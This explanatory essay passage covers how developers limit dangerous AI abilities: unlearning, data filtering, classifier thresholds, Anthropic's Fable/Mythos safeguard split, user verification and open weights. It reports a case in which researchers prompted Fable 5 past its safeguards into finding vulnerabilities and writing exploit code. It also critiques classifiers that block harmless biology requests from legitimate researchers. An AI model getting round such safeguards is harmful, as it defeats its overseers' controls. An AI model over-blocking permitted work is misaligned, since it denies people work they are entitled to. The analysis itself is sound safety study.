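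The effect varied widely among viral families. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the largest model's score by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The developer chose the topic but did not control which skills within it the model lost. HIV vaccine researchers would lose a useful tool, while predictions about influenza would barely change for anyone. Further training on the removed families also undid the protection, restoring the largest model's performance for an estimated $47 to $79 in computing time.

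Training text can also be labeled by source instead of topic. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) assigns each source its own selection of neurons from a shared pool, so that a developer can later switch off what the model learned from that source. This could remove what the model learned from one paper without removing its knowledge of the whole field, but someone still has to decide which papers are too dangerous, and other papers may contain the same facts.

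*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared filters for weapons-related training data among its priorities. Developers who shared a filter would split the cost of expert labelling, and none would have to decide alone what to remove. But any vaccine research that the filter wrongly removed would be missing from every model trained with it.

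## Restricting access when an ability cannot be separated

A developer who cannot remove a dangerous ability without harming useful ones can leave it in the model and restrict who uses it, or for what. Unlearning and data filtering are meant to limit what the model knows, so that it can help with vaccine design but not pathogen enhancement. With access controls, the model can still help with both, and a separate system determines which requests or users reach the full model.

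Doctors handle some risky drugs similarly. They cannot make warfarin safe for everyone, so they choose who takes it and adjust the dose carefully.

When a dangerous ability cannot be separated from useful skills, a developer can still allow some uses and block others, because restricting access removes nothing from the model. This can lead to different mistakes than removal does, such as turning away a vaccine researcher or letting an attacker through.

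### One model in two forms

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend important software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards.

Fable 5 runs behind classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other subjects. At launch, a flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user received a notice. When software developers connected to Fable 5 directly, a flagged request was instead blocked and they received the reason, unless they had set up a fallback.

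The biology block was deliberately broad. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had covered only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, and the company was no longer sure that this was enough. One reason was a test in which models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a kind of viral vector. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The skill is useful for gene therapy, but Anthropic warns that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

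Another exercise shows how hard the two uses are to separate. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists outperformed all three teams with plant disease specialists. Experts estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Although the task was purely defensive, Anthropic considers the result its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might help create novel weapons, because it suggests the model can substitute for rare expertise.

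Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 rather than delay the whole release until the classifiers were more precise. It reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but this average, like an overall MMLU score, can hide a large effect on one subject. Most people use the model for subjects other than biology and chemistry, so biologists could trigger the safeguards in almost every session without raising the average much.

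### False positives and false negatives

A classifier can block a permitted request (a false positive) or miss a forbidden one (a false negative). Most classifiers score each request and block those above a threshold, so a developer can move the threshold to reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other.

In this invented example, a model receives 9,900 harmless biology requests and 100 harmful ones, and a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks.

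| Block scores above | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 99 | 30 | 59% |
| 50 | 495 | 10 | 85% |
| 20 | 1,980 | 1 | 95% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 catches 20 more harmful requests and blocks 396 more harmless ones, or about 20 for each harmful request caught. Lowering it again to 20 catches nine more harmful requests and blocks another 1,485 harmless ones, or 165 for each one caught. Because harmful requests are rare, most blocked requests are harmless at every threshold.

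A better classifier can improve this trade-off. Retraining could, for example, cut the number of harmless requests blocked in the last row by 85%, from 1,980 to 297, with still only one harmful request missed. But the developer could also cut that number by 75% without retraining, by moving the threshold back to 50, which would let nine more harmful requests through. Blocking fewer harmless requests therefore doesn't by itself show that a classifier has improved.

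Anthropic knowingly blocks some harmless requests as a "safety margin", which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The margin helps against jailbreaks because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier usually gets answers only to requests that were probably harmless anyway.

Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

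Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but produced more false positives in routine coding and debugging. The safety gain in this case was probably small, because Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

### How the restrictions changed

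*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic narrowed the biology block in August. Staff rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, spelled out the harmless uses in detail and consulted experts. They then used these rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, fell by about 85%.

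Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now reached Fable 5 far more often. Anthropic attributes the improvement partly to the new classifier distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones more accurately. It checked that the classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figure for how much it missed. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better accuracy and how much from a more lenient boundary.

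The update did much less for vaccine researchers. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Anthropic intends the classifier to block dual-use research, so even a classifier with no false positives would block a vaccine researcher's question about a virus.

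Anthropic narrowed the cyber restrictions in September with Fable 5.1. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, users could ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, but not to develop ways of exploiting them. Requests for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission, still went to an Opus model. Anthropic expected the cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool.

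The same arrangement continued with the 5.2 models, released on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations that want the fuller abilities for security or biomedical work must apply for Mythos 5.2.

The models in each pair share the same weights, so the difference between their scores roughly measures how much the safeguards reduce useful performance. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a test of scientific research, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. These losses are small compared with those that aggressive unlearning can cause, but the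 scores are again broad averages.

### Attempts to reduce the ability itself

Anthropic has also tried to weaken a dangerous skill in a publicly released model. When it launched Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means reducing them more than its other abilities. Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, reported that the company had toned down the model's cyber uses. Anthropic itself was more cautious. It described an experiment but gave neither the method nor the result.

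The published comparisons cannot show whether efforts to weaken Opus 4.7's cyber skills worked. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Mythos Preview, the most capable Claude model at the time, scored 83.1%. But Opus 4.7 was less capable in general, so it would probably have scored lower even without such efforts. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.7 is notably better than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, at advanced software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks. Even if cyber skills improved less than coding did, many other differences between the two models' training could explain it, and gains on different benchmarks cannot be compared point for point.

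To isolate the experiment's effect, Anthropic would need to compare two versions of Opus 4.7 whose training was otherwise identical. It would also need to test defensive skills such as patching, because a lower attack score could come with a similar loss in defence. Any safeguards left on during a test could also lower the score without any change to the weights.

Anthropic did not specifically train Opus 5 for cyber tasks, but this is a weaker way to reduce an ability because a model can still acquire such skills from general programming training. The later Opus 5.5, a general model, scored 67.6% on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Because the public can use Opus 5.5, protection depends on classifiers that block most cyber work.

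### The case for verifying users

Verifying users adds information that a classifier cannot reliably get from the conversation, such as where the person works and what the work is for. Barez and colleagues called for access controls that take this kind of context into account.

Anthropic runs two such schemes. The Cyber Verification Program began with Opus 4.7 and was meant for people who look for vulnerabilities or test systems by attacking them. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access, so that security teams could apply for the one that suited their work. Approved teams face fewer blocks and can use the most capable models, while the public versions still block most cyber work.

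The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology. Anthropic gives the program's members a version of Mythos with biology safeguards designed for professional research, but leaves the other safeguards in place. A vaccine laboratory can therefore get help with virology without getting help with hacking. GRAM could in principle offer a similar choice, but much of the restricted knowledge would be missing from the public version instead of blocked.

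These controls are also easy to revise. Anthropic cut biology blocks by 85% within two months without retraining the main model, which a developer who had filtered the pretraining data could not have done. A company that runs the model can watch for misuse after granting access. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor their use, although it is introducing a system that lets customers store the data themselves.

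### Who gets left out

Verification helps only the people who can obtain it. In August, Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to Opus-class models while the first participants joined its life sciences programme. The next month, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of organisations in the United States, although a vaccine laboratory elsewhere might have had just as good a reason to use it.

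Complaints began as soon as Fable 5 came out. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the safeguards flagged harmless requests and stopped some sessions mid-task. Rerouting does less harm than refusal because the user still gets an answer from a capable model, but users doing difficult research lose the extra capability they wanted the better model for.

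Selective access also raises the question of who should decide who gets it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that it creates a new centre of power, because AI companies now help choose which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI has a trusted-access programme too. If both Anthropic and OpenAI turned down a security firm, the firm and its clients could fall behind their competitors.

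Vetting also rejects some legitimate users and admits some malicious ones. If a company requires applicants to have a long record and belong to an established institution, it will exclude small laboratories and independent security researchers, who find many real vulnerabilities. If it requires less, impostors will get through more easily. An approved organisation may still employ someone with bad intentions, or an employee's account may be stolen. The June suspension showed how little a company may know about its users, since Anthropic could not reliably establish even their nationality.

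Access controls stop working if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the whole model, including everything that the classifiers keep from the public. Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated state with ample resources could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights, but did not think that such states were making this a priority. A model that had lost the dangerous knowledge would be less useful to steal.

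### Published weights

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the access that a thief would get by stealing them. The company cannot check who downloads the model or withdraw it later. This is the main safety argument against publishing the weights of a highly capable model.

Even if one company keeps its weights private, others may publish a model with similar abilities. One way to build such a model is distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic treats distillation as a safety risk because someone could release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. It blocks suspected attempts and has made one well-known distillation technique harder to use.

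Supporters of open models answer that published weights let outside researchers inspect a model, adapt it and use it without asking a company's permission. This argument gained some force in June, when the government restricted Fable 5 and every user lost access at once, including vaccine researchers and defenders who had done nothing wrong. Nobody could have taken a downloaded model away from them, but for the same reason, a dangerous release cannot be reversed.

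Restricting a model also achieves less when a freely available model can already do the same task, because the restriction inconveniences defenders and barely slows attackers. In the Amazon case, one of the weaker models that reproduced Fable 5's findings was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models. Anthropic accepts part of this reasoning in its proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, which gives a low score for capability gain if existing tools can do the same thing. The argument is much weaker for abilities that only the strongest private models have, which are the ones Anthropic reserves for Mythos.

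A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot choose who uses the model or for what purpose. Any protection must come from keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model during training or removing it afterward, and that protection has to survive further training by anyone who downloads the weights.
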